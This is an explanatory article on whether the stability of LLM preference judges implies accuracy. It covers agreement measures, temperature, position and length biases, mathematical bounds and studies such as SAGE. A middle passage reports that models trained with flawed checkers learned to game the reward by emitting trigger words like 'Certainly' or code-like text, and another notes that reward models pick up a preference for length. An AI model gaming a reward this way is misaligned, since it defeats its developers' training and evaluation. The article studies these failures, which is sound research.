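# Consistency versus correctness in larger and reasoning preference judges

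## What a preference judge does and why its stability is ambiguous

A preference judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers to it, and names the better answer. Often it also reads a written principle that defines "better". Developers use preference judges in place of human raters because a model can compare thousands of pairs in the time a person needs for a few. They use the verdicts to train and score other models. A judge whose verdicts change from one run to the next is of limited use for either purpose, so researchers measure how stable the verdicts are. Larger judges and judges that reason before answering do better on some of these measures, but this does not establish that their verdicts are more accurate.

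Suppose the principle is "choose the more honest answer" and the prompt asks whether an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China. One answer is a single sentence saying no, because the wall is far too narrow to make out from that distance. The other has five paragraphs with headings, covers the dynasties that built the wall and the materials they used, and falsely claims that the Apollo crews saw it from the lunar surface. The short answer is better, but the principle is vague. "Honest" could mean accurate or forthcoming with detail, and the second reading gives some support to the long answer.

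Suppose three judges each compare this pair twenty times, ten times in each order. The first picks the short answer twelve times and the long answer eight times, the second always picks the short answer, and the third always picks the long answer. Ranked by stability alone, the second and third judges tie at the top, although the second is always right and the third is always wrong. The first judge ranks last, even though it is right more often than the third.

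Telling the two steady judges apart requires reference labels, the verdicts against which researchers score a judge. (Where these labels come from and how far to trust them are separate questions.) Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the reference labels. Stability refers to any measure of how much a judge's verdicts agree with each other, whether or not they match the labels. A cue is a feature, such as length, polish, position or authorship, that can sway a verdict without making the answer better. A default is a judge's tendency to follow a cue regardless of quality. A stable error is a wrong verdict that the judge repeats.

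### From verdicts to training data and scores

AI preference labels of this kind go back to *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) sought to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They showed a "feedback model" a conversation, a principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), and recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. They drew the principle for each comparison at random from a set of sixteen, one of which was to choose the less harmful response, the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. They used the probabilities from 182,831 such comparisons as training targets for a preference model, a second network that scores individual answers, and then used reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards high-scoring answers. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional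 AI* (2023), tried a much shorter constitution and acknowledged that this left important normative questions to an opaque model. The judge in the Moon example likewise has to decide whether detail counts as honesty, since the principle leaves that open.

A few months after Constitutional AI, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) also used a preference judge, this time to evaluate chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they had GPT-4 pick winners between chatbots' answers to 80 two-turn questions and ranked the chatbots by the share of comparisons they won. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The paper also reported that judges tend to favour longer answers and the answer shown first, and may favour their own. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency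 from 65.0% to 77.5% when the order of the answers was swapped. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues still left the examples out of their default prompt, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

Both uses have since grown. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairwise comparison by a judge is now a core part of training for models such as Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Judges also pick the best of several candidate answers to show the user, a use that *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists alongside the other two.

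### Why a repeated error does more harm than a random one

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in labels. Random errors vary unpredictably from item to item and push the labels in no particular direction, while systematic errors depart consistently from the intended meaning.

Given a thousand pairs like the Moon question, the wavering judge, right 60% of the time, produces about 600 labels for the accurate answer and 400 against it. A preference model trained on them still learns to prefer accuracy, though by a weaker margin than clean labels would give. The judge that follows length produces a thousand labels for the long answer, so a model trained on them learns to prefer length. Collecting another thousand labels from either judge makes its pattern clearer to the model. *Rater State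 Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the corresponding theoretical argument about human raters. Independent errors centred on the true preference fade as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation even when every rater works alone. Experiments with deliberately spoiled labels support the claim about independent errors.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model (another name for a preference model) scored 0.804 on the test set RewardBench after training with a quarter of its labels randomised, and 0.757 with half randomised. Its score fell to about the level of guessing (0.532) only when all the labels were randomised. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found reward models fairly robust to flipped labels, though the flips made them less confident in their choices.

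Random errors in a judge's labels cancel out only up to a point. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the winner and the loser in a growing share of training pairs. One reward model kept its accuracy above 61% with up to 30% of pairs swapped, but the gap between its scores for good and bad answers had already halved when about 16% were swapped. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the pairs swapped, which leaves the labels with no information. A reward model can therefore pick up a preference for length from labels that do not contain one, so random errors in a judge can still do harm.

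Systematic errors can do far more damage than random ones. The clearest demonstration comes from a related setting, where a checker marks single answers right or wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted checkers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. They then had the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, kept most of its correct working and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as the output. That model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a sound checker, according to figures in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

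The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. An initially rare error becomes common if training rewards whatever triggers it, and a random error has no trigger to learn. Systematic errors that only reject good answers did less harm, since the model could usually learn to avoid them. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of such checkers also concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, with exceptions such as Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped at random. None of these checkers compared two answers, so applying the result to preference judges is an inference. That inference seems safe for length, which a model can easily increase during training.

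Adding more judges does not solve the problem if they share the same bias. *RoPoLL* (2026) tested ways to combine a panel of judges and found that plain averaging worked slightly better than the other methods against unbiased noise. The more robust methods were worth using only when some of the judges were biased.

### What the stability measures pick up

Repeat agreement is how often a judge gives the same verdict when the same comparison is run again unchanged. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but about three pairs in ten never produced a dissenting verdict, while a few split almost evenly. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so some of these reversals may be due to order.

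Repeat agreement depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a judge gives answer A a 51% probability and answer B 49%. At temperature 1 it samples in those proportions, so two runs agree about half the time. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the judge chooses A on every run. Repeat agreement rises from about 50% to 100%, but the judge is no better at comparing the two answers.

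Temperature 0 therefore nearly guarantees high repeat agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, Yagubyan saw reversals in 2.8% of runs for one judge and 7.9% for the other, and points to request batching and numerical rounding on providers' servers as an explanation.

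Lowering a judge's sampling temperature reduces random variation in its verdicts but does not correct its bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated runs, depending on the judge, while how harshly each judge marked barely changed. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that lower temperatures made outputs more consistent on a trust-evaluation task, with no clear link to accuracy.

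Order-swap agreement is how often a judge picks the same answer when the two answers change places. It detects order bias that repeat agreement misses. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, as Norman and colleagues point out, but it fails every order swap. Feng and colleagues found that inconsistency between orders hardly changed with temperature, so chance explains little of this failure.

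A judge's verdicts are transitive if, whenever it prefers answer A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the verdicts form a cycle. With four candidate answers per prompt, Liu and colleagues found cycles in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They interpret cycles mainly as a sign of random error and note that a systematic habit, such as always preferring the longer answer, is consistent. A judge with that habit ranks answers by length, so its verdicts are transitive.

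The table shows these measures for four idealised judges on pairs like the Moon question, where the longer answer is wrong. The wavering judge chooses the right answer with 60% probability, independently on each run.

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Order-swap agreement | Cycles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavers, 60% right | 52% | 52% | Possible | 60% |
| Follows quality | 100% | 100% | None | 100% |
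| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | None | 0% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | Possible | 50% |

Swapping the order of two responses reveals whether a judge defaults to a position. Length, polish and authorship stay the same after the swap, so a judge that follows any of these cues passes the test. How much a given level of stability implies about accuracy is a theoretical question.

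### Three sources of a stable verdict

A judge can be steady because it is sensitive to quality. In the Moon example, such a judge detects the false claim about the Apollo crews on every run. A judge can also be steady because it follows a default, such as choosing the long answer for its length. Or it can be steady because it has learned the popular but false story that the wall is visible from the Moon, and so marks the short answer down for denying it.

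A default and a mistaken belief produce the same wrong verdict here, but editing the answers can distinguish them. If the long answer is cut to one sentence that keeps the false claim, a judge with a default for length loses its reason to prefer it, while a judge with the mistaken belief still picks it. Balancing the lengths of answers would therefore help only with the first judge, and the second needs better information. A model trained on the first judge's verdicts learns to pad its answers, while one trained on the second's learns a falsehood.

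A judge can form a mistaken belief about a problem it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with candidate answers in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of the problems when asked separately, so the candidate answers had misled it. Asking it to work through the problem first cut the failures to 6 of 20, though it often copied the mistake it was supposed to catch. Having it solve the problem before it saw the candidates, then showing it that solution when it judged, cut them to 3.

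One judge can draw on all three sources, and the mix probably varies with the pair of answers. In the same study, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the competing chatbots widened. When two answers are close in quality, a default has more room to influence the verdict, and a vague principle gives it even more.

### What "larger" and "reasoning" mean for a judge

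A larger judge is one with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested range from 8 billion parameters to more than 100 billion. Developers of closed models seldom publish the figure, so researchers often have to use price or release date as a proxy for size. But newer or more expensive models also differ in their training data and methods, so the cleanest comparisons are between models of different sizes in one family, built the same way. A larger model usually knows more, which should make it more likely to catch the Apollo error. But if its training rewarded length, size alone won't remove a preference for longer answers, and a larger model might apply that preference more consistently.

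A reasoning judge writes an extended chain of reasoning before its verdict. In 2022 this meant adding an instruction to think step by step. Many current models are trained to reason at length, and users can often set how much effort the models spend. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) notes that the GPT models it tested allow temperature changes only with reasoning switched off. Comparing the same judge with and without reasoning may therefore also change the temperature, which would make the effect of reasoning harder to measure.

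Reasoning can also raise a judge's confidence and accuracy by different amounts. Bai and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning clearly improved larger models' accuracy on 438 test comparisons. But the models tended to name a winner in their reasoning before giving the final answer, which pushed the probabilities for (A) and (B) close to 0 or 1. These probabilities did not match how often the models were right, and training on them unadjusted produced an assistant with more extreme responses. The researchers got their best results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which preserved the direction of each verdict but removed most of its confidence.

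## What stability implies about accuracy in theory

Suppose a preference judge compares the same two answers many times and picks the better one with probability p on every run. Two runs agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Repeat agreement, or a for short, is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)²

*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* splits agreement in the same way for an observer who responds to the same stimulus twice. When a judge must choose between two answers, two wrong verdicts always agree because only one of the answers is wrong. If the judge can also declare a tie, two wrong verdicts can differ and the formula no longer holds.

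The formula gives the same result for p and for 1 − p, so a judge that is right 90% of the time is exactly as stable as one that is wrong 90% of the time. Solving for p gives both possibilities:

p = (1 ± √(2a − 1)) / 2

If a is 0.82, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, and p is either 0.9 or 0.1. On the Moon question, a judge with 82% repeat agreement therefore picks the accurate answer either 90% or 10% of the time. Another thousand runs would give a more precise estimate of a, but both solutions would remain. Reliability coefficients calculated from the verdicts alone have the same limitation. With a reference label for the pair, researchers can tell which solution is correct.

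### From one pair to a dataset

Some pairs in a dataset are easier for a judge than others, so p and a vary from pair to pair. The average of a still limits average accuracy. On a single pair, p is √(2a − 1)/2 above or below one half. Average accuracy is furthest from one half when p falls on the same side of one half for every pair, and its distance from one half is then the average of the single-pair distances.

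The square root is a concave function, which means that the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. For example, take one pair with a = 0.5 and another with a = 1. Their distances from one half are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Putting the average agreement of 0.75 into the formula gives a distance of about 0.35, which is larger. So if A is average repeat agreement and P is average accuracy,

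(1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2 ≤ P ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Average repeat agreement | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 72% |
| 70% | 18% | 82% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A judge that is equally stable on every pair can have any accuracy between the two limits, depending on the share of pairs on which it is usually right rather than usually wrong.

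The upper limit is known from vision research. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, Neri (2015) uses it to work out how closely a computational model could match a person's choices between two displays, given how often the person repeats their own choices. Reference labels are also a fixed set of choices, so the limit also applies to a judge's accuracy.

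Low stability therefore reveals much more about accuracy than high stability does. A judge with 60% repeat agreement cannot be right more than 72% of the time, and calculating this limit requires no reference labels. The range of possible accuracies widens as agreement rises, and at 100% agreement any accuracy is possible.

Yagubyan's two judges went against their own majority in 13.6% of verdicts. Their accuracy could therefore have been anywhere from 13.6%, if the majority was wrong on every pair, to 86.4%, if it was right on every pair.

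Some judges are very stable but no more accurate than chance. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled judges repeatedly at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs that includes answers written to mislead judges. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of pairs. Across the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors in separate runs ranged from 0.944 to 0.972. With average accuracy P and error correlation ρ, two runs disagree with probability 2P(1 − P)(1 − ρ), so these figures imply that two runs of Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 97% to 99% of pairs.

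If this judge had been 46.3% likely to be right on every pair, its repeated runs would have agreed about 50% of the time. Instead, it was almost always right on some pairs and almost always wrong on others. A majority vote over five runs raised its accuracy only to 48.2%, since the runs mostly repeated the same mistakes.

### Sharpening a judge without improving it

Sharpening a judge makes it always give the verdict it was already more likely to give on each pair. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is right with probability 0.8 on 80 of 100 pairs and 0.3 on the other 20. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The probability that two runs on the same pair agree is 0.68 for the easier pairs and 0.58 for the harder ones, or 0.66 on average.

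After sharpening, the judge is always right on the 80 pairs and always wrong on the 20 harder ones. Accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and repeat agreement from 0.66 to 1, although the judge still favours the same answer on every pair. It has gained no new ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and its accuracy on the harder pairs falls from 0.3 to 0.

The effect of sharpening on overall accuracy depends on the mix of easier and harder pairs. With 40 easier pairs and 60 harder ones, sharpening would lower accuracy from 0.50 to 0.40, while repeat agreement would still rise to 1. With these probabilities, sharpening raises accuracy only if more than 60% of the pairs are easier ones.

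Setting the temperature to 0 sharpens a judge that gives its verdict as a single token without reasoning first. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* draws a similar distinction between an observer that picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option being correct and one that always picks the likelier option. The extreme probabilities that Bai and colleagues saw suggest that written reasoning may also sharpen verdicts.

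Majority voting sharpens more gradually. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of votes grows, the chance that the correct answer beats an incorrect one tends to 1 if the correct answer is more likely on a single run, to 0 if it is less likely, and to 1/2 if the two are equally likely. The table applies majority voting to the judge above, counting each majority decision as one verdict.

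| Votes per verdict | Accuracy on 80 easier pairs | Accuracy on 20 harder pairs | Overall accuracy | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.760 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.786 | 0.86 |
| 13 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.807 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 |

Accuracy peaks at 13 votes and then falls slightly, while repeat agreement keeps rising. Beyond that point, more votes barely improve accuracy on the easier pairs, but they reduce how often the judge gets the harder ones right by luck. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) analysed such mixtures of easier and harder items in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, and their formula for the best number of votes also gives about 13 here. They also saw accuracy rise and then fall in experiments where GPT-3.5 voted on multiple-choice questions.

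*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained with a reward for agreeing with their own majority answer. It proves that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

In a related experiment, He and colleagues rewarded a small model for confidence while training it on one mathematics problem at a time. On 22 of 25 problems, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

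Retraining can do more than sharpen a model's existing preferences, however. He and colleagues also trained the model on six problems where the training mostly reinforced wrong answers, and it still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Changing a model's parameters can affect its preferences on other problems, which lowering the temperature cannot do. These models were solving problems rather than comparing answers, so a judge might respond differently.

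### Where the remaining errors are

Sharpening the judge in the example leaves 20 errors, all on pairs where it is perfectly stable, so filtering out unstable verdicts would not remove any of them. In practice, stability usually carries some information about accuracy, and how much seems to depend on the material.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two recent models on finance questions, mostly from professional exams, and checked whether the answers survived changes such as rewording, reordered options and translation. About 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others, so consistency was a useful signal of correctness. But about 90% of the answers were highly consistent, and they contained 60% of all the errors. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the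 question.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement was a much weaker sign of correctness on graduate-level science questions with four options. Across 50 samples per question, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 82% of the time. That answer was right on 48% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, their shared answer was wrong almost half the time.

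The two studies show that stable errors can make up most of a capable model's mistakes. A model can also be more stable without being more accurate, as with GPT-4.1. However, neither study had models compare two answers, and the formula for two-way verdicts does not apply to four options.

### A judge with a default

The sharpening example doesn't explain why the judge prefers the wrong answer on 20 of its pairs. One possible reason is a default. The simplest way to add a default to the theory is to let both quality and a single cue, such as greater length, influence the verdict. A pair is cue-aligned if the better answer has the cue, and cue-opposed if the worse answer has it, as in the Moon question.

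It is convenient to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, log-odds of 1 about 73%, and log-odds of 3 about 95%. Negative values mean that the judge is more often wrong than right. The model has two weights. Discernment, w_q, measures how strongly the difference in quality pulls the judge towards the better answer, and w_d measures how strongly the default pulls it towards the cue. The log-odds of a correct verdict are then

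- w_q + w_d on cue-aligned pairs
- w_q − w_d on cue-opposed pairs

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model for judges that favour their own answers. It treats a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias, and passes the difference between two scores through the same logistic function that converts log-odds into probabilities.

This illustrative example compares three judges on a dataset in which 80% of the pairs are cue-aligned. The base judge has w_q = 1 and w_d = 0.5. The second judge has more discernment (w_q = 3) and the same default (w_d = 0.5). The third has the same discernment as the base judge (w_q = 1) and a much firmer default (w_d = 3).

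| Judge | w_q | w_d | Repeat agreement | Accuracy | Accuracy on cue-aligned pairs | Accuracy on cue-opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| More discerning | 3 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Firmer default | 1 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

More discernment and a firmer default both raise repeat agreement from 0.67 to 0.93, so the two changes look equally good if we measure only stability.

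Accuracy on the whole dataset is a limited check, because the firmer default raises that too, from 0.78 to 0.81. The judge gains 16 percentage points on the cue-aligned pairs and loses 50 on the cue-opposed ones, but there are four times as many cue-aligned pairs. It now picks the worse answer in 88% of cue-opposed pairs, up from 38%, but a researcher who saw stability and overall accuracy rise together could easily conclude that it had become better at judging.

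This happens because the cue is real evidence in such a dataset. If 80% of the longer answers are better, a judge that knows nothing else should favour the longer answer with log-odds of about 1.4. A weight of 3 is too high, since it would suit a dataset in which 95% of the longer answers were better. As w_d grows from 0.5, accuracy rises to a peak of about 0.82 near w_d = 1.8. It then declines towards 0.80, the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer.

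The judge with the firmer default beats the base judge only if more than about 75% of the pairs are cue-aligned. Training a model on a judge's verdicts could lower that share, because the model may learn to write long answers whether or not they are good. On an evenly split dataset, the base judge would be right 72% of the time, the more discerning judge 95% and the judge with the firmer default 55%.

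Lowering the temperature can also look like greater discernment. If a judge samples its verdict directly from its probabilities, cutting the temperature to a third multiplies both weights by three. The base judge would then have weights of 3 and 1.5, in the same ratio as before, but its repeat agreement would be 0.92 and its accuracy 0.95. Lowering the temperature cannot fix the judge with the firmer default, because its default outweighs its discernment. At temperature 0, it would be wrong on every cue-opposed pair. Comparing two judges' discernment therefore makes sense only at the same temperature.

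Collecting more verdicts does not correct a default either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) had judges compare statements, some of which included an extra clause that sounded authoritative but had no content. In one test, a ranking method that did not account for the judges' preference for these clauses ranked the wrong statements highest, and more comparisons did not help.

The model also assumes the same gap in quality for every pair, which is a simplification because a default has more influence when two answers are close. If the answers are equally good, a default of 1 raises the chance of picking the longer one from 50% to 73%. If quality already adds 3 to the log-odds of picking the longer answer, the same default raises the chance only from 95% to 98%.

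This analysis also leaves out mistaken beliefs. A judge with no default might have log-odds of 3 for the correct response on 90% of pairs and −3 on the other 10%, where it believes something false. Its repeat agreement would be 0.91 and its accuracy 0.86. If the false beliefs are unrelated to length, the judge would be equally accurate on cue-aligned and cue-opposed pairs. Comparing the two kinds of pair can therefore reveal a default, but a judge that shows no difference may still make stable errors.

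### What happens when the assumptions fail

The agreement formula assumes that repeated runs on the same pair are independent. Stored responses break this assumption. If a provider saves the judge's first verdict and returns it for every later request, repeat agreement is 100% even if fresh runs would give different verdicts. Solving for p then gives the false result that the judge is always right or always wrong on that pair.

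Runs can also agree less often than independent runs would, for instance if the judge sees its earlier verdict and is asked to reconsider. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on each of two runs but is never wrong on the same comparison both times. Its repeat agreement is then 80%. The table of limits gives a maximum accuracy of 89% for that level of agreement, slightly below the judge's actual 90%.

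A looser limit holds without independence. When two verdicts on a pair disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore at least half the rate of disagreement, or (1 − a)/2, so accuracy is at most (1 + a)/2. Accuracy is also at least (1 − a)/2, because at least that share of verdicts must be right.

This limit also applies to order swaps. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally repeatable on the JudgeBench benchmark, with reliability coefficients of 0.979 and 0.978. But Qwen 3 8B changed its choice on 36.7% of pairs when the answer order changed, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaged over the two orders, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy can be at most about 82%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

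A preference for one position raises a judge's repeat agreement and lowers its order-swap agreement. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when the better answer comes first and 65% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 80%. If it were right 80% of the time in both orders, repeat agreement and order-swap agreement would both be 68%. With the position preference, repeat agreement rises to 72.5% and order-swap agreement falls to 63.5%. In general, if the average accuracy is m and the difference between the orders is d, order-swap agreement is 2m² − 2m + 1 − d²/2. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the same expression for the expected agreement of two separate decision makers. Repeat agreement within each order is 2m² − 2m + 1 + d²/2, so a stronger position preference makes a judge look more consistent on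 repeats.

Cycles limit accuracy in a similar way, since at least one verdict in every cycle must be wrong. Feng and colleagues counted the fewest verdicts they would have to change to make a judge's preferences fit a single ranking, and argued that the judge must have made at least that many errors. Each judge gave 30 verdicts per question, comparing every pair of six similar answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most coherent of the thirteen judges, needed about four changes per question, so at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the minimum was about 30%. A judge that ranks answers by length would have a minimum of zero, even if many of its verdicts were wrong.

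The logistic model assumes a single cue, but real judges may follow several at once. Suppose a judge has a discernment of 1 and defaults of 2 for length and 2 for a confident tone. If the worse answer is longer but the better one sounds more confident, the defaults cancel and the judge is right 73% of the time, as it would be with no defaults. If the worse answer is both longer and more confident, accuracy drops to 5%. A researcher who sorted these pairs by length alone would average the two cases and get a misleading estimate of the length default.

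Position is the easiest cue to separate from the others, because experimenters can swap the order without editing the answers. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) asked judges to compare candidate answers with a fixed anchor answer on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favour whichever answer comes first. If the score is +2 when the candidate comes first and 0 after the swap, half the difference (1) is the judge's preference for the candidate and half the sum (1) is its preference for the first position. By this method, position dominated Nemotron's verdicts, while DeepSeek and Qwen had only a small position preference. The method still counts a preference for the candidate's length as a judgment of its quality.

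Finally, accuracy is defined only when one answer is correct. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers that differed in elaboration but not in content, and it chose the more elaborate answer every time. These choices show a strong default, but none was an error because neither answer was better.

A vague principle causes a related problem even when the answers do differ in quality. Two judges that apply different readings of "honest" could both have perfect repeat agreement on the Moon question, but their accuracy would depend on which reading the person who wrote the reference label used.

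## Studies that measure stability and accuracy in the same judges

In theory, a perfectly stable judge can have any accuracy, but in real judges stability and accuracy may go together. If the abilities that make a judge stable usually also make it accurate, researchers could rank judges by stability without collecting reference labels. Several studies have measured both properties in the same judges, and their results appear to conflict. Some find that stability and accuracy rise together, while others find very stable judges that are not much better than chance. Much of the conflict comes from treating order-swap agreement and repeat agreement as the same thing.

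### The best evidence for stability

Feng and colleagues make the strongest case that stable judges are good judges. They built SAGE, a test suite that scores judges without reference labels. Its 650 questions come mostly from RewardBench 2 (a labelled benchmark for judges and reward models), and the rest come from logs of real chatbot conversations. Each question has six answers, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in a full run. A cheap commercial model can complete the run for less than $7.

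SAGE computes two numbers from these verdicts. The first, order inconsistency, is the share of pairs on which the judge's two verdicts conflict. A pair counts if the judge prefers whichever answer comes first, or if it picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. The second, which can be called ranking violations, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

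In the suite's easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. Feng and colleagues ran thirteen judges on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, with clashes on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, which is still better than the human raters in the same study. Claude 3 Haiku did worst on the easy version (27.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B did worst on the hard one (57.3%).

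Feng and colleagues found that judges that were more consistent on SAGE also tended to make fewer errors on labelled pairs. They measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the judges in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation between order inconsistency and error rate was 0.80 on the adversarial subset of LLMBar and 0.89 on the 599 SAGE questions that have labels from RewardBench 2. For ranking violations, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.88.

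The LLMBar figure is lower but more informative, because the worse answer in that subset is superficially more appealing. If the consistent judges had been consistent because of firmer defaults, they should have chosen these answers more often than the other judges did, but they chose them less often. Across this panel, then, the more consistent judges seem to have been the better ones.

Even with a correlation of 0.80, a judge's rank for consistency typically differs from its rank for accuracy by two or three places out of thirteen. Thirteen judges is also a small sample, and a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.45 to 0.94.

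Mahbub and Feng (2026) report the same pattern in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, with five judges and a different task. The judges read a long story or article, a question about it and two models' answers, only one of which was correct. The larger models changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places, and they were also more accurate.

Five judges are a small sample, but the way Mahbub and Feng measured accuracy makes the result more convincing. When a judge changes its choice, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so a study that counts both will find some link between inconsistency and errors by arithmetic alone. Mahbub and Feng discarded the inconsistent pairs before they measured accuracy, and the more decisive judges were still more accurate.

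### What SAGE leaves out

Feng and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that SAGE can serve as a proxy for accuracy, because the number of ranking violations is a lower bound on the number of errors. The argument is sound, but the actual number of errors can be much higher than that bound.

A judge that always picks the longer answer has no clashes and no ranking violations, so it gets a perfect score on SAGE, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and every other judge. It gets this score even when its verdicts are wrong. About half of its 30 verdicts are wrong if length has nothing to do with quality, and all 30 are wrong if the answers get worse as they get longer.

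The lower bound therefore can't show that a consistent judge is accurate, so the case for SAGE as a proxy has to rest on the correlations. The two measures provide less evidence than they appear to because they are nearly the same. If two verdicts on a pair clash, at least one has to change before the verdicts can fit a ranking, so every clash adds at least one violation. On the easy version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 1.08 clashes and 1.09 violations per question. Across all thirteen judges and both versions, clashes account for between 89% and 99% of the violations, and the rest come from cycles and other contradictions between pairs.

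Chance doesn't explain many of the clashes either. Feng and colleagues had a judge repeat its verdicts 20 times on each of 800 pairs, and a single verdict matched the judge's usual one about 97% of the time. SAGE therefore mostly measures how much a judge is swayed by the order of the answers, which is only one cue among several.

The same limit applies to the improvements that Feng and colleagues report. They attribute much of the inconsistency to what they call situational preference, in which a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had the judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair, order inconsistency fell by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%. This supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the criteria were good, since a fixed rule that rewards detail would also make verdicts more consistent.

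Five of the six judges that other developers had fine-tuned on preference data were more consistent on the hard version than their base models. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuned judges usually make better judgments. But the training could also have given some of them stronger default preferences, which would make them more consistent without making them more accurate. Feng and colleagues suspect that biased training data harmed the one judge that got worse.

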